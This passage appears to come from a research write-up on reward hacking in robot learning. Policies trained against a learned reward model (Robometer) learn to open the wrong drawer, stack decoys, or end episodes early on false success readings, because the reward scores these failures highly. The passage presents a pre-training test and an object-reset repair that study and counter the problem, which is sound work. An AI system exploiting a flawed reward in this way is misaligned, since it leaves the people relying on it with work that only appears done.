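1. Run the starting policy on a set of test episodes.
2. Label each episode as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every episode with the reward model.
4. Compare the mean score of wrong-object failures with that of the episodes they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

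This test takes 120 to 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 for one training run. On a physical robot, a person can label the videos. When Luo and colleagues used Robometer to score the starting policy's 120 physical trials, wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, while the average across all trials was 0.10, so the test would have flagged Robometer on real images too.

The test was right in all nine main comparisons, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training. But someone who always expected trouble from an ordinary learned reward, and none from the repaired version described below, would have been right in seven of the nine. The test did better than that guess only on the two stacking arrangements where an ordinary reward turned out to be safe.

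The test also finds only failures that someone has thought to label and that the starting policy already produces. Because it is run before training, it can't catch an exploit that first appears during training. Retraining a classifier on the states the policy visits can address such an exploit.

If a reward fails the test, stopping training early does not solve the problem, because it limits the increase in wrong-object failures but also gives up most of the gain in success. From the second starting policy, ten rounds of training against Robometer raised success by 1.1 points and wrong-object failures by 0.7 points. Forty rounds raised them by 8.4 and 3.8 points.

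Another option is to train a reward for the specific task. Luo and colleagues trained a small success classifier on 384 labelled drawer episodes, including some from earlier policies optimized against learned rewards. The classifier gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.05, below the overall average of 0.12. Training a policy on this reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying the classifier's score by that of Robometer, a much larger general model, made no clear difference on this task.

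### Stopping at the first apparent success

In most of these experiments, the reward was Robometer's estimate of success at the end of the episode. Liang and colleagues instead recommend training robots with a reward at every step, equal to the predicted progress minus 1, and ending the episode as soon as the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6.

One false reading at any moment is then enough to end the episode as a success, as with a false road sign under the any-segment rule.

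An open drawer is more than a momentary false reading, but opening the wrong drawer still benefits the policy because it ends the episode sooner. Luo and colleagues applied the stopping test to 4,464 stored episodes from their noise-selection experiment. Wrong-object failures triggered it 89 percent of the time, and successes 73 percent. The average trigger came at step 236 of 300 for wrong-object failures and step 295 for successes, perhaps because the upper drawer was already partly open. If predicted progress were 0.5 during the 59 steps between those averages, stopping at the earlier step would save the policy about 30 points.

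Training the drawer policy with this method raised success by 5.7 points and wrong-object failures by 11.1.

### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues also repaired the reward without retraining the reward model. Their method uses the simulator to remove whatever credit the robot earned by moving objects that the instruction did not name:

1. Let the robot finish the episode, storing the simulator's state at each of the eight moments that the reward model will see.
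2. In a copy of each state, return every unnamed object to its original position. Leave the robot and the named objects as they are.
3. Render new images and give them to Robometer with the same instruction.

If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer back where it started and the middle drawer still closed. In the drawer task, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. The average for successes fell only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.61.

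Training policies on the repaired reward raised their success rate in simulation by 14.1 points. Wrong-object failures rose by only 1.9 points, about as much as with the ground-truth reward. On the physical arm, the policies succeeded in 18.3 percent of trials and opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had increased decoy stacks, the repaired reward eliminated them and raised success from 19 to 82 percent.

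Luo and colleagues ran a control to check whether rendering the images a second time affected the scores by itself. They rendered the final state again without moving anything back. Three stacking policies trained this way stacked the decoy in 47, 88 and 91 of 128 episodes, up from 26 before training. In the drawer task, wrong-object failures rose from 72 to 133 of 512. The improvement therefore came from returning the objects to their original positions.

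A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than a millimetre. The starting policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successful episodes, so the rule withheld the reward from almost every success. After training with this rule, only 25 of 512 episodes succeeded.

The repair needs a simulator that can identify and reposition every object, and a simulator with that much information could often compute a ground-truth reward instead. The repair does avoid the work of defining success for each task. It also assumes that the instruction names everything the robot needs to move. If the robot had to clear a box out of the way to reach a cup, putting the box back could produce an impossible scene. Because the robot and the named objects stay where they are, the repair would not remove a false grasp that depends on the camera angle.

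All of this evidence comes from two tasks. Luo and colleagues also scored each task from a fixed reward camera and matched the physical camera's position to the simulated one, without systematically varying the viewpoint. An open upper drawer should look open from most angles, but some views might make it easier to tell the drawers apart. The repair already involves rendering stored states again, so rendering them from other camera positions would test this with little extra work.
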